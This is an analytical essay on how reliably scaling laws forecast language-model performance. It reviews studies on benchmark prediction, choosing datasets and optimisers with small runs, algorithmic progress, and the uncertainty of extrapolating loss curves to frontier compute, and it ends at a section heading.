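In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on common benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, which combines related measurements into a smaller number of components, to look for a few underlying abilities that could account for most of the differences between models. Three components explained about 97 percent of the variation in scores. The first, a general measure of performance, explained nearly 80 percent, and the other two mainly reflected reasoning and programming.

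If models' scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, a prediction that explains 97 percent of the variance still has a typical error of about 3.5 points (20 × √0.03). That error is small compared with the gap between a very weak model and a very strong one, but it could easily reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

Within a family, the group modelled each underlying ability S as a straight line in the logarithm of training compute:

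S = θ × log C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more ability from the same compute. For the general measure, the line explained over 90 percent of the variation within each family they examined. They then used the ability measures to predict scores on harder tests. They report that they could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, and that some abilities that seem to emerge suddenly actually follow a smooth S-shaped curve when there are enough models to fill in the gaps.

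The method predicts GPT-4's score on agent tests from its scores on ordinary benchmarks, not from its training compute. This helps researchers who want to know whether an expensive agent test adds information beyond cheaper benchmarks, but they can only make the prediction once the model exists. To forecast a score from compute before training, they would also need the values of θ and ν for the model's family, which requires smaller models trained with the same recipe. Ruan and colleagues registered their fitted laws and promised to check them against later models, which is a stronger test than predicting models already on the list.

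Model families differ, so it is risky to infer the effect of compute from a chart of public models. *Prescriptive Scaling* (2026) estimates the scores attainable at each level of compute and finds that the boundary for mathematics has moved over time, which a single curve of scores against compute would miss. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) studies how developers' design and data choices affect benchmark results alongside scale.

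Release date is the most obvious source of confusion, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. Suppose that ten times the compute adds 5 points to a score with methods held fixed, and that better methods add 4 points a year. If developers increase compute tenfold every two years, the largest models will gain 13 points over that period, 5 from compute and 8 from better methods. Someone who plots their scores against compute would wrongly attribute all 13 points to compute.

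Other differences can make compute look less important than it is. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. The small model benefits from the compute used to train the larger one, but the usual 6ND estimate doesn't count that compute. Developers can also raise some scores with no additional compute by adding mathematics or code to the training data. If the models that use these methods are mostly small, the curve will look too flat.

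Test contamination, the presence of benchmark questions in training data, can distort the curve in either direction, depending on which models were trained on the questions. In one of these studies, Schaeffer's group found that the INCITE models behaved somewhat differently from the other four families, and suspected that INCITE's training data contained benchmark questions. Outsiders can check for contamination only in fully open models.

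Comparing models within one family removes many of these differences, because its members often share a training recipe and a release date. But most families have only three to five sizes, which is why researchers wanted to combine families. Adjusting statistically for release date or training data can help if developers disclose enough, but it can't separate the effects of two changes that always happened together.

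### Which forecasts hold up

The evidence supports a claim close to the narrow one OpenAI originally made. A developer that keeps its recipe and data mix fixed can often forecast a larger model's score to within a few points, provided the benchmark has many questions and small models already score clearly above chance. Forecasts of averages are more accurate than forecasts of single benchmarks. Ai2's results on MMLU and HellaSwag support the claim for extrapolations of up to 200-fold, but its results on ARC show that forecasts can be inaccurate even for a benchmark that meets these conditions fairly well.

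Outsiders have not confirmed the claim at the 1,000-fold extrapolation OpenAI reported. Ai2 came closest when it used the same ladder to forecast OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter model, which used nearly 600 times as much compute as the largest ladder run. The errors were larger than for the two smaller targets, though the forecasts were again more accurate on the least noisy benchmarks.

The controlled studies also stop before post-training, which can change scores considerably. Ruan's group found some evidence that the gains from some techniques, such as prompting a model to reason step by step, can be predicted from weaker models. None of these studies forecast a finished assistant's score from small pretraining runs alone.

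Forecasts are weakest for abilities that small models lack, because if those models all score zero, there is no trend to extrapolate. These are often the abilities that regulators and safety teams most want to know about in advance. Forecasting them would require a test that records partial progress, such as the probability of a correct answer or success on individual steps of a task, and evidence from larger models that this progress eventually leads to complete solutions.

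## Whether methods and datasets that win in small runs also win in larger ones

A developer choosing between two datasets or training methods only needs to know which will be better at full size. This can be easier than forecasting the loss for each, because an error that shifts both forecasts equally doesn't change their order. It can also be harder, because the difference between two good options may be smaller than the error of even an excellent forecast.

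### How a small-scale winner can lose

Suppose recipes A and B approach the same irreducible loss, and that their reducible losses at training compute C are

A: 1.00 × (C/10^18)^−0.15

B: 1.05 × (C/10^18)^−0.16

| Compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss, A | Reducible loss, B | Compute A needs to match B, as a multiple of B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.000 | 1.050 | 0.72 |
| 10^20 | 0.501 | 0.503 | 0.98 |
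| 10^22 | 0.251 | 0.241 | 1.33 |
| 10^24 | 0.126 | 0.115 | 1.81 |

The curves cross at about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, where (C/10^18)^0.01 equals 1.05. A team that tested both recipes at 10^18 FLOP would choose A and then waste almost half its compute at 10^24 FLOP.

A second test at 10^19 FLOP would also favour A, but A's lead in reducible loss would have shrunk from 5 percent to 2.6 percent. This would be the team's only warning, and random variation between runs makes it easy to miss. If the irreducible loss is 1.8 and repeated runs vary by 0.35 percent, as Cerebras found for its small models, the variation is about a fifth of A's lead at 10^18 FLOP and about half of it at 10^19.

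### Choosing between 25 datasets

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study by Ai2 and its university partners, measured how often using small runs to choose a dataset leads to the right choice for a larger run. The team trained models on 25 versions of public training data, which differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. They used 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, all with 100 tokens per parameter, and three random seeds. They completed all three runs for each dataset at 1 billion parameters but stopped the second and third runs early at smaller sizes.

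DataDecide compared 25 pretraining datasets in all 300 possible pairs. For each pair, it tested whether the dataset that produced the better small model also produced the better model at 1 billion parameters, based on the average score over three seeds and ten multiple-choice tests. Results at 150 million parameters predicted the better dataset about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, training a model of that size takes roughly 2 percent of the larger model's compute.

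An 80 percent success rate still means about 60 wrong choices out of 300. Many of these were probably between datasets of nearly equal quality, where the wrong choice makes little difference. Some pairs may not have a clear winner at the larger size, since the standard deviation between seeds on a single test was up to 2 points for some datasets.

Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting a curve to several small models and extending it, and none picked better datasets than ranking them at a single small size with the same compute. In principle, scaling laws should do better, because they can predict a crossing and a ranking at one size can't. Curves in their data did cross often, but they found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. Fitted slopes are also noisy, and in the example above an error of 0.01 in one exponent would hide the crossing.

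The reliability of small runs depended heavily on the benchmark. Very small models were enough to rank the datasets well on ARC Easy, but on BoolQ the rankings were little better than chance until the runs were almost as large as the target. On two coding benchmarks, small models solved too few problems for a useful ranking, but using the probability they gave to correct solutions instead raised the rankings' success rate to about 80 percent. The same change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

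The target models in *DataDecide* used about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than an eight-hundredth of Chinchilla's compute, and no model was trained on more than 100 billion tokens. A strict quality filter can win at that length but leave too little text for a run of several trillion tokens, so the developer has to repeat documents or loosen the filter. The experiment's runs were too short to detect a reversal of that kind.

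### Faster optimisers and weak baselines

Most language model developers have long used AdamW as their optimiser, but several research groups have reported alternatives that reach the same loss 1.4 to 2 times faster. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that many of these groups had compared a carefully tuned new method with a poorly tuned AdamW. They showed that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of the claimed improvements.

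A Stanford group compared eleven optimisers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For models of up to 520 million parameters, it adjusted each optimiser's settings one at a time until no single change helped. It measured each optimiser's speedup by calculating how many more tokens AdamW would need to reach the same final loss.

No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The best ones, such as Muon and Soap, adjust each layer's weights together as a matrix instead of one by one. Their speedup over AdamW fell from as much as 1.4 times for the smallest models to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. They also need up to 10 percent more arithmetic per step, which could cancel most of the gain at that size. The average benchmark scores of the 1.2-billion-parameter models were almost the same, 67.2 for AdamW and 67.0 for Muon. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted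 that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but the study didn't include a model that large.

The finding about weak baselines is convincing, but it is less certain that the advantage over AdamW shrinks with size. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Muon, Soap and a third matrix method stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They rescaled the learning rate by rules like those in *Tensor Programs V* and lowered weight decay as the models got wider. When they scaled these settings incorrectly, the advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew.

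The Stanford group extrapolated the best settings for 1.2 billion parameters from smaller models. It checked them with a full search only for AdamW, where the extrapolated settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. For Muon, it adjusted only the learning rate with scale, not weight decay, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Very small errors in loss can change the conclusion. The longest run at 1.2 billion parameters used 193 billion tokens. At that scale, according to the refitted Chinchilla constants, a 1.1-fold saving in tokens is equivalent to lowering loss by only about 0.005, and a 1.4-fold saving by about 0.019. If imperfect settings had raised the Muon model's loss by 0.014, they would account for the entire decline from a 1.4-fold to a 1.1-fold saving.

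The ranking of optimisers also depends on conditions that change as developers scale up. Wen and colleagues at Stanford found that Muon was usually best near 20 tokens per parameter but that Soap overtook it at eight or more times that ratio. Another group had found that two other optimisers beat Muon, a result Wen and colleagues attribute mainly to that group's much smaller batches. Rankings could also reverse during training as the learning rate fell, so comparing optimisers before training ends can lead developers to choose the wrong one.

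Developers have also used versions of Muon in much larger models, including Kimi K2 and Marin's 535-billion-parameter model. Those runs show that Muon works at scale, but without matching AdamW runs, they don't show how much compute it saved.

### Efficiency gains that grow with compute

An advantage can also grow with scale, in which case small tests understate it. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), a group mostly from MIT, tried to reproduce that gain by removing the improvements from a small modern model.

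Most of the individual improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to the Transformer, they made a small model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separately measured gains would have given 21.7. Some improvements evidently fix the same weakness, so a developer who multiplies the gains from separate tests will overstate the total.

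The researchers then compared scaling curves. An early Transformer recipe and a modern one had nearly the same exponent, so the later improvements saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested. The LSTM's loss fell more slowly as compute increased. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The researchers extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, and estimated a 3,360-fold total gain.

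| Source of the gain | Estimated factor at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer with Kaplan's split between parameters and tokens | 352 |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Other improvements, including mixture-of-experts models | 2.6 |

The experiments support the direction of this result much better than its size. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates to more than 100,000 times as much compute. The factor of 3.7 is calculated on the assumption that developers followed Kaplan's advice before 2022, which is unknown for many models.

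Tuning is a problem here too. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale Transformers but have published little about scaling LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that thorough tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's curve. Results from the same small models also can't rule out slight differences in exponent among the newer improvements, because a difference of 0.01, as in the example of A and B, changes the ratio of reducible losses by only about 2 percent for each tenfold increase in compute.

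The work does show that a rate of algorithmic progress means little without a baseline. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers seems to become about 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, even if its design never changes. The same series shows no annual progress when compared with an ordinary Transformer, because it stays about twice as efficient at every size.

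### Comparing whole curves

In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of training models on images with captions, and found that the better method changed as the runs got larger. They could test this reversal repeatedly. CLIP learns to match each image with its caption, and MaMMUT learns to do that and also to write the caption. They trained both in 15 model configurations on up to 3 billion examples, and tuned the batch size, learning rate and warmup.

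CLIP made fewer errors at small compute budgets, but MaMMUT overtook it between 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP. The order reversed in roughly the same range on three public datasets and in tests of image classification and retrieval. A version of the experiment with a constant learning rate and 98 percent less compute showed the same trend. Such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, though the tests share much of the same code and many of the same models.

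The group also used the curves to predict larger models' accuracy on the ImageNet classification test. For a CLIP model trained on 12.8 billion examples, the prediction was 79.6 percent, and an earlier project had measured 79.2. For the equivalent MaMMUT model, the prediction was 82.0 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 81.5 to 82.6, but the model the group trained and released scored 80.3.

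MaMMUT was therefore ahead, as predicted, but by 1.1 points instead of 2.4, and it had used about a fifth more compute. Both large models saw each example about nine times, whereas the predictions assumed little repetition. Repetition may have hurt MaMMUT more, or its curve may have overestimated its performance. The overestimated margin matters to a developer deciding whether a more complicated method is worth the extra work.

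### Marin's mixture-of-experts recipe

Marin has tested a change of recipe at a much larger scale, training a 129-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with 10^23 FLOP. Hall reports that the model was 6.7 times as efficient as the dense Delphi recipe in theory, counting only arithmetic operations, and 3.6 times as efficient in practice on Google's TPU v4 chips. The second figure also reflects how fast the chips perform those operations, so the new recipe apparently ran at a little over half the dense recipe's hardware efficiency.

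*Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes where such losses come from. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many expert subnetworks, which may sit on different chips. The chips then spend time exchanging data, filling unused places in batches and running less efficient calculations. In Marin's 535-billion-parameter run, the model's required arithmetic used 21.5 percent of the chips' peak capacity. The system also dropped 3.4 percent of token-to-expert assignments to keep the work evenly divided.

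The factor of 6.7 is good evidence that the new recipe's advantage survives at 10^23 FLOP, but it doesn't come from directly comparing two matched models. A dense model would need about 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP to match the result, and Delphi's largest run used 10^23, so Marin must have relied on Delphi's fitted law for at least part of the comparison. If that law is still accurate to 0.2 percent at that scale, the resulting uncertainty under the Chinchilla conversion is little more than 10 percent, which is small compared with a factor of 6.7. The figure applies to the whole recipe and doesn't isolate the effect of using experts.

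For the 535-billion-parameter model, Dial describes a mixture of measurement and judgment. Marin set the learning rate with a formula fitted to smaller runs:

Adam learning rate = 0.087571 × tokens^−0.3461 × width^−0.3448 × √(tokens per batch)

This gives a learning rate of about 0.00076 for 18 trillion tokens, a width of 6,144 and batches of 46.1 million tokens. The main part of the optimiser, a version of Muon, used 13/3 times that rate.

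Marin had also tested the general design at several scales. It had trained a 32-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 326 billion tokens (about 10^22 FLOP), and then the two larger models at around 10^23 FLOP. The team kept close to those designs for the full run. Some details had much less evidence behind them. For example, Marin moved the input embeddings to a different update rule after tests at 9 × 10^18 FLOP, nearly 300,000 times less compute than the full run.

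Other choices depended on time and hardware. Marin had 768 Nvidia GB200 chips from mid-July and wanted the best possible model by December. It allowed about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 in reserve. Each week the team asked whether another week of work on hardware efficiency would produce a better final model than starting at once. Dial writes that the hardware efficiency achieved in practice influenced the design more than how well an architecture learned or how quickly it could serve users. Wojdyla adds that a better way of dividing experts among chips let Marin increase the model's total size from 360 billion to 535 billion parameters while keeping the number of active parameters about the same.

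Marin also wanted a design close to those in published research, so that later reinforcement learning work could use existing results. Scaling curves could not have settled these questions. The combination worked in the finished model, but that doesn't show that each choice was the best one.

### Developers' claims about efficiency

When a developer announces that a new method is twice as efficient, outsiders need to know the compute scale, the baseline, and whether the figure measures operations or hours. Marin could truthfully advertise an efficiency figure of either 6.7 or 3.6. A company can report a larger number, without having made more progress, by comparing its new recipe with one from several years ago instead of with its own previous model.

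Picking the best of many ideas also inflates such figures. Suppose a team tries 20 ideas that make no difference, and repeated runs vary by 0.35 percent. On average, the luckiest of the 20 will look about 0.65 percent better than a well-measured baseline. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, that is equivalent to a compute saving of about 13 percent at 10^20 FLOP. A fresh run of the winning idea would expose the error, but outsiders seldom learn whether a developer did such a run.

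Scale-dependent gains also affect forecasts of AI progress. Many forecasters assume that algorithms would keep improving even if compute stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress too, because some improvements reach their full benefit, or become noticeable at all, only in large runs. Their evidence comes mainly from two changes, both made by 2022, so it casts doubt on the usual assumption but can't yet support a different forecast.

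Outsiders can test a published method at three or four modest compute budgets, tuning the old and new recipes equally, and check whether it saves the same share of compute at each. Such a test can refute a claim that the share is the same at every scale, but not a claim that the benefit appears only at 10^25 FLOP. If the developer keeps the method secret, outsiders can't run even the small test.

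## How far a fitted curve can be extended

Marin's registered forecast for its largest Delphi model extended a curve by a factor of about 300 in compute. The largest closed models are much further from anything outsiders can train, and small errors in a curve grow as it is extended. The table compares several models with xAI's closed model Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and as of July 2026 still listed this as the largest known training run.

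| Model | Access | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the figure | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT 13B | Open | 2.3 × 10^22 | Published size and data | 22,000 |
| Pythia 12B | Fully open | 2.4 × 10^22 | Published size and data | 21,000 |
| Largest Delphi model | Fully open | 1 × 10^23 | Reported by Marin | 5,000 |
| Marin 535B | Open development | 2.5 × 10^24 | Published size and data | 200 |
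| Llama 3 405B | Open-weight | 3.8 × 10^25 | Reported by Meta | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 1.5 × 10^26 | Outside estimate, speculative | 3 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 5 × 10^26 | Outside estimate | 1 |

Estimates of training compute for closed models are rough. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 "Speculative" and puts the true value between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It based its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's remarks about cost, and the top of that range is nine times the bottom.

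The gap has probably widened since Grok 4 came out in July 2025. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend held, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would have used 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, 25,000 times as much as Delphi. This figure is an extrapolation, not an estimate for a particular model. Poleg charts the record from Epoch AI's database in *Frontier training compute* and warns that recent estimates may be revised.

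### An uncertain exponent

An error in the exponent shows how quickly a forecast can go wrong. Take the reducible loss of 0.215 that the refitted Chinchilla formula gives at 10^23 FLOP, and extend it 5,000-fold to Grok 4's compute with two slightly different exponents:

0.215 × 5,000^−0.178 = 0.047

0.215 × 5,000^−0.158 = 0.056

The difference is 0.009, about half a percent of a total loss of 1.87. But a developer who planned on 0.178 and got 0.158 would need 2.9 times as much compute to reach the expected loss.

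At this scale, even a forecaster who predicted that the model would reach the irreducible loss exactly would be wrong by only 2.5 percent.

Delphi's result is reassuring about the exponent, at least for its own recipe. If Marin's exponent had been wrong by 0.02, its forecast would have missed by about 1.3 percent after a 300-fold extension. It missed by no more than 0.2 percent, which corresponds to an error in the exponent of about 0.003. If the curve were extended from 10^23 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, an error that small would make the compute estimate wrong by less than a fifth. This calculation uses constants from DeepMind's data and assumes that the formula and the irreducible loss are right.

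### An uncertain irreducible loss

Researchers can't measure the irreducible loss, or floor, directly, so they infer it from how the curve bends. However, a lower floor with a smaller exponent can produce almost the same bend as a higher floor with a larger one. The table shows two curves constructed to illustrate this. The first has a floor of 1.82 and an exponent of 0.178, and the second has a floor of 1.79, an exponent of 0.168 and a reducible loss of 0.241 at 10^23 FLOP.

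| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss with a floor of 1.82 | Loss with a floor of 1.79 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^18 | 3.192 | 3.176 | 0.5% |
| 3 × 10^20 | 2.425 | 2.430 | 0.2% |
| 1 × 10^23 | 2.035 | 2.031 | 0.2% |
| 5 × 10^26 | 1.867 | 1.848 | 1.0% |

Delphi covers budgets up to 10^23 FLOP. Over that range the curves differ by no more than about half a percent, and at the top they differ by about as much as Delphi's forecast error. Repeated runs of Cerebras's small models varied by 0.35 percent, so a forecaster could easily choose the wrong curve.

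At Grok 4's compute, a developer on the higher curve would need 20 times as much compute to close the 1 percent difference, while one on the lower curve could match the higher curve's loss with about a sixth of the compute. Delphi's success therefore limits the error in the exponent much less than the previous calculation suggests, because the floor is uncertain too.

Larger runs would make the two curves easier to distinguish. At 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the compute of Marin's 535-billion-parameter run, they differ by about 0.6 percent. A forecast as accurate as Delphi's could tell them apart at that scale, but one accurate only to within 1 percent could not.

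### Formulas that diverge beyond the data

Both of those curves have the same form, and that form may be wrong. The Chinchilla formula adds its two penalties, so it assumes that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one.

StepFun, a Chinese AI company, tested this assumption with about 1,000 models, which took roughly 3 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, found that the benefit of more data depends on model size, and proposed a formula called Farseer:

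L(N,D) = U(N) + B(N)/D^A(N)

Here the size of the data penalty, B, and its exponent, A, both change with the number of parameters, N. U is the part of the loss that more data can't remove. Each of these three functions has three constants, so the formula has nine, compared with Chinchilla's five.

Meta's researchers proposed a simpler change in *Skaling*, which raises the sum of the two penalties to a power:

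L(N,D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

The formula is the same as Chinchilla's when k is 1. If k is below 1, a large model gains more from extra data than a small one does. Meta fitted the formula to 302 of StepFun's published runs and got k = 0.41. It got k = 0.31 on a separate set of its own runs.

Both groups held back larger runs to test their formulas. The table gives the average error in predicted loss.

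| Held-out runs | Chinchilla formula | Farseer | Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepFun's larger runs, tested by StepFun | 2.68% | 0.50% | not tested |
| StepFun's larger runs, tested by Meta | 2.46% | 2.43% | 2.31% |
| Three of Meta's own runs, about 10^22 FLOP | 5.17% | 3.98% | 0.70% |
| StepFun's 112 highest-compute runs across 14 ratios of tokens to parameters | 2.34% | 0.80% | 0.60% |

The additive Chinchilla formula did worst in every test, although it fitted runs inside the range well.

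The ranking of the two newer formulas is less clear. Farseer's error on StepFun's larger runs was 0.50 percent when StepFun fitted the formula and 2.43 percent when Meta did. Meta left the largest models and longest runs out of its fit, so it had to extrapolate further. It also had trouble fitting Farseer's nine constants, even with StepFun's procedure.

A third group got results closer to StepFun's. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, refitted Farseer to 400 of the runs, and it did clearly better than the Chinchilla formula on the seven larger runs. Their own formula, which also allows for repeated data, did about as well as Farseer. StepFun had published the seven results before both this test and Meta's, so neither was a forecast.

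These tests also extend the fitted curves only a short way. StepFun's 25-billion-parameter test model has only about four times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit, though StepFun described it as more than ten times beyond the scale of the fit. According to Bryant and Liu, the seven test runs used 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. Even over this range, the error depends on how far the curve is extended. When StepFun fitted Farseer to models of up to 5.4 billion parameters, its error on models with 6.4 billion was 0.06 percent. When the fit included only models of up to 1.9 billion parameters, the error was 0.60 percent.

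Grok 4's compute is about 120,000 times that of the largest run in StepFun's grid. The next table extends Meta's two fits of StepFun's data to Grok 4's compute, at 20 tokens per parameter. The losses are approximate because they are calculated from Meta's rounded constants, and they can't be compared with losses on DeepMind's text.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Chinchilla formula | Skaling | Difference |
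|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^21 (edge of StepFun's grid) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 2% |
| 1 × 10^23 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 9% |
| 5 × 10^26 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 34% |

On Meta's own runs, the gap between the formulas grows from about 1 percent to about 20 percent. The choice of formula causes these gaps, which are too large to be explained by any plausible amount of noise in the small runs.

Skaling's better record on nearby runs doesn't make its distant forecast reliable. On StepFun's data, its fitted irreducible loss is 0.03, compared with 0.45 for the Chinchilla formula. Meta's researchers don't take this to mean that text is almost perfectly predictable, because k and the floor E can compensate for each other and none of the runs is large enough for the loss to level off. Farseer has a similar problem. With StepFun's fitted constants, U falls from 0.45 bits per character at 1 billion parameters to 0.10 at a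 trillion. It keeps falling towards zero beyond that, so the formula can't be right for arbitrarily large models, although it can describe today's models well.

The formulas also imply different ways to divide a larger compute budget between parameters and training tokens. StepFun concluded that the best number of tokens per parameter rises steadily with compute, and noted that recent Llama and Qwen models follow this trend. But developers often train on extra tokens to make a model cheaper to serve, so their choices are poor evidence about the compute-optimal ratio. Meta found that the best ratio on StepFun's runs falls as compute grows, and an estimate taken directly from the losses, without either formula, also fell. On Meta's own runs, the ratio rises. The optimal ratios from the Skaling and Chinchilla formulas differ about tenfold at ten times the compute in StepFun's data, and up to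 a hundredfold at frontier scale.

A developer can avoid part of this problem by keeping the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed and fitting loss to compute alone. Meta tried this on StepFun's runs, fitting a separate power law for each ratio. For ratios of 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, the average error was 0.77 percent, compared with 0.88 percent for the Skaling formula and 3.47 percent for the Chinchilla formula. If α and β are equal, both formulas reduce to the same kind of curve at a fixed ratio, a power law with a floor. A successful extrapolation with one recipe, such as Delphi's, therefore can't show which formula is right, and it is of little help to a developer who wants to change the ratio.

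### Prediction intervals outside the fitted range

The usual intervals around a prediction reflect only how far the known runs scatter around the curve, so they don't capture all this uncertainty. Bryant and Liu explain that bootstrapping, which refits the curve to random samples of the runs, has the same weakness. With more runs, the refitted curves lie closer together and the interval shrinks, even if every curve bends the wrong way beyond the data.

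In Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's Pythia-like simulation, ordinary 95 percent intervals had a joint coverage of only 61 percent at compute scales beyond the fit. If joint coverage requires all the held-out losses to fall inside their intervals, even correct intervals would score below 95 percent. For example, five independent 95 percent intervals would all contain their losses 77 percent of the time. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from how Bukkapatnam and Karuturi measured coverage.

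One proposed alternative is conformal prediction. A forecaster fits the curve to some of the runs, uses it to predict others that were held out, and sets a prediction interval wide enough to cover most of the errors. A fault in the formula therefore widens the interval if it affects the held-out runs. In the same simulation, conformal intervals intended to cover 90 percent of cases covered 89.7 percent.

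This guarantee holds for any formula, but it requires the new run to be exchangeable with the runs set aside, meaning that its error is no more likely than any of theirs to be the largest. A model trained with 5,000 times more compute might not meet this condition.

Bryant and Liu test extrapolation on runs whose results are already known. They sort the runs by compute, fit the smallest 40 percent, predict the larger ones and record the errors. They then repeat this, raising the cut-off by 5 percentage points each time, until it passes 85 percent. The errors show how inaccurate the formula was over extrapolation distances available in the data, but not how inaccurate it will be over much longer ones. A conformal interval with 90 percent coverage needs errors from at least nine earlier, comparable forecasts, which outsiders don't have for 5,000-fold extrapolations of loss.

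Calculations based on past runs also cannot account for a change that does not appear in those runs. Suppose that the exponent is 0.178 up to 10^24 FLOP and 0.12 above it. Every run up to Delphi's largest would still fit the original curve. At 5 × 10^26 FLOP, however, the reducible loss would be 0.068 instead of the predicted 0.047. The original curve predicts a reducible loss of 0.068 for a model with about an eighth of the compute. A forecaster can widen the interval to allow for such a bend, but must use judgment to estimate its likely size because the data contain no information about it.

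### From a factor of 300 to 5,000

Delphi's forecast is good evidence that a fixed, well-tuned recipe can follow a smooth curve up to 10^23 FLOP. It makes a large error in the exponent over that range unlikely and shows that the recipe didn't break down before reaching that scale. The curve is unlikely to fail immediately above 10^23 FLOP, so the result also supports forecasts somewhat beyond it.

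Delphi's evidence supports a 5,000-fold extension much less than a 300-fold one. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 5,000 is about one and a half times as far as a factor of 300, and the 5,000-fold extension starts where Delphi's evidence ends. The full extension from Delphi's small fitted runs to Grok 4 is about 1.5-million-fold.

A frontier developer may not need to extrapolate so far. Before a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it could train a model with 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of one percent of the compute, and then extrapolate by a factor of 300. It could also train models in between and correct the curve before using the rest of the compute. Delphi's success is more relevant to this procedure than to a single extrapolation from academic-scale runs, but it doesn't show that a 300-fold forecast is as accurate at the higher scale. The floor matters more there, and the developer may have changed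 its training practice since the smaller runs.

Meta could make a much longer extrapolation test possible without training another model. If it published the loss of its Llama 3 flagship on the text it used to evaluate its small scaling runs, along with those runs' exact losses, outsiders could compare how well different formulas extrapolate over a 3,800-fold increase in training compute. An analyst could commit to a fitting method before seeing the flagship's loss, though the result would not be a registered forecast.

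## How frontier training differs from the runs outsiders can inspect

A scaling curve, even a perfectly fitted one, describes only the training recipe that produced its data. Most public scaling laws come from dense models trained on roughly one pass through natural text, with no further training. The largest closed models probably differ on all of these points, and their developers give few details. Even if a curve extrapolates well to larger scales, outsiders therefore need a separate reason to think that findings from open runs apply to those models.

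### The extrapolator's circle

Toxicologists face the same problem when they test a suspected poison on rats because they can't test it on people. The result is useful only if rats and people respond alike. To establish that, it seems, the toxicologists must already know how people respond, which would make the rat test unnecessary. The philosopher of science Daniel Steel discusses this difficulty, called the extrapolator's circle, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

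Steel proposes working out the mechanism in the accessible case, then comparing only the stages where the two cases are likely to differ. If every earlier difference that matters must also show up at some later stage, a comparison at that stage can replace many others. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a mould poison that often causes liver cancer in rats but rarely in mice. The liver turns aflatoxin into a reactive compound that damages DNA unless an enzyme neutralises it first, and mice neutralise it much faster than rats. Researchers could compare these steps in human liver tissue without exposing anyone to the poison, and they found that the tissue resembled the rat's more closely.

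A training run also has stages. The developer prepares text, trains a base model on it, and then post-trains that model to be an assistant. The base model's loss on held-out text seems like a good measure to compare late in this process, because any fault in the data, architecture or settings that makes the model worse at prediction will raise it.

The comparison works less well than in toxicology, partly because loss doesn't capture everything that affects a model's later performance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with equal loss can differ in ability if their training data differ. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model did over 2 percent worse on several benchmarks after instruction tuning if it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion.

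Whether aflatoxin causes cancer in people is also mostly a yes-or-no question, while a scaling forecast needs a number. Two processes can share every stage and still differ in an exponent. Steel's method can therefore give outsiders good grounds for expecting loss to keep falling in a closed run, but much weaker grounds for predicting by how much. Outsiders also have no equivalent of the liver tissue unless a developer releases measurements from inside its own runs.

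### Sparse models, reused text and longer training

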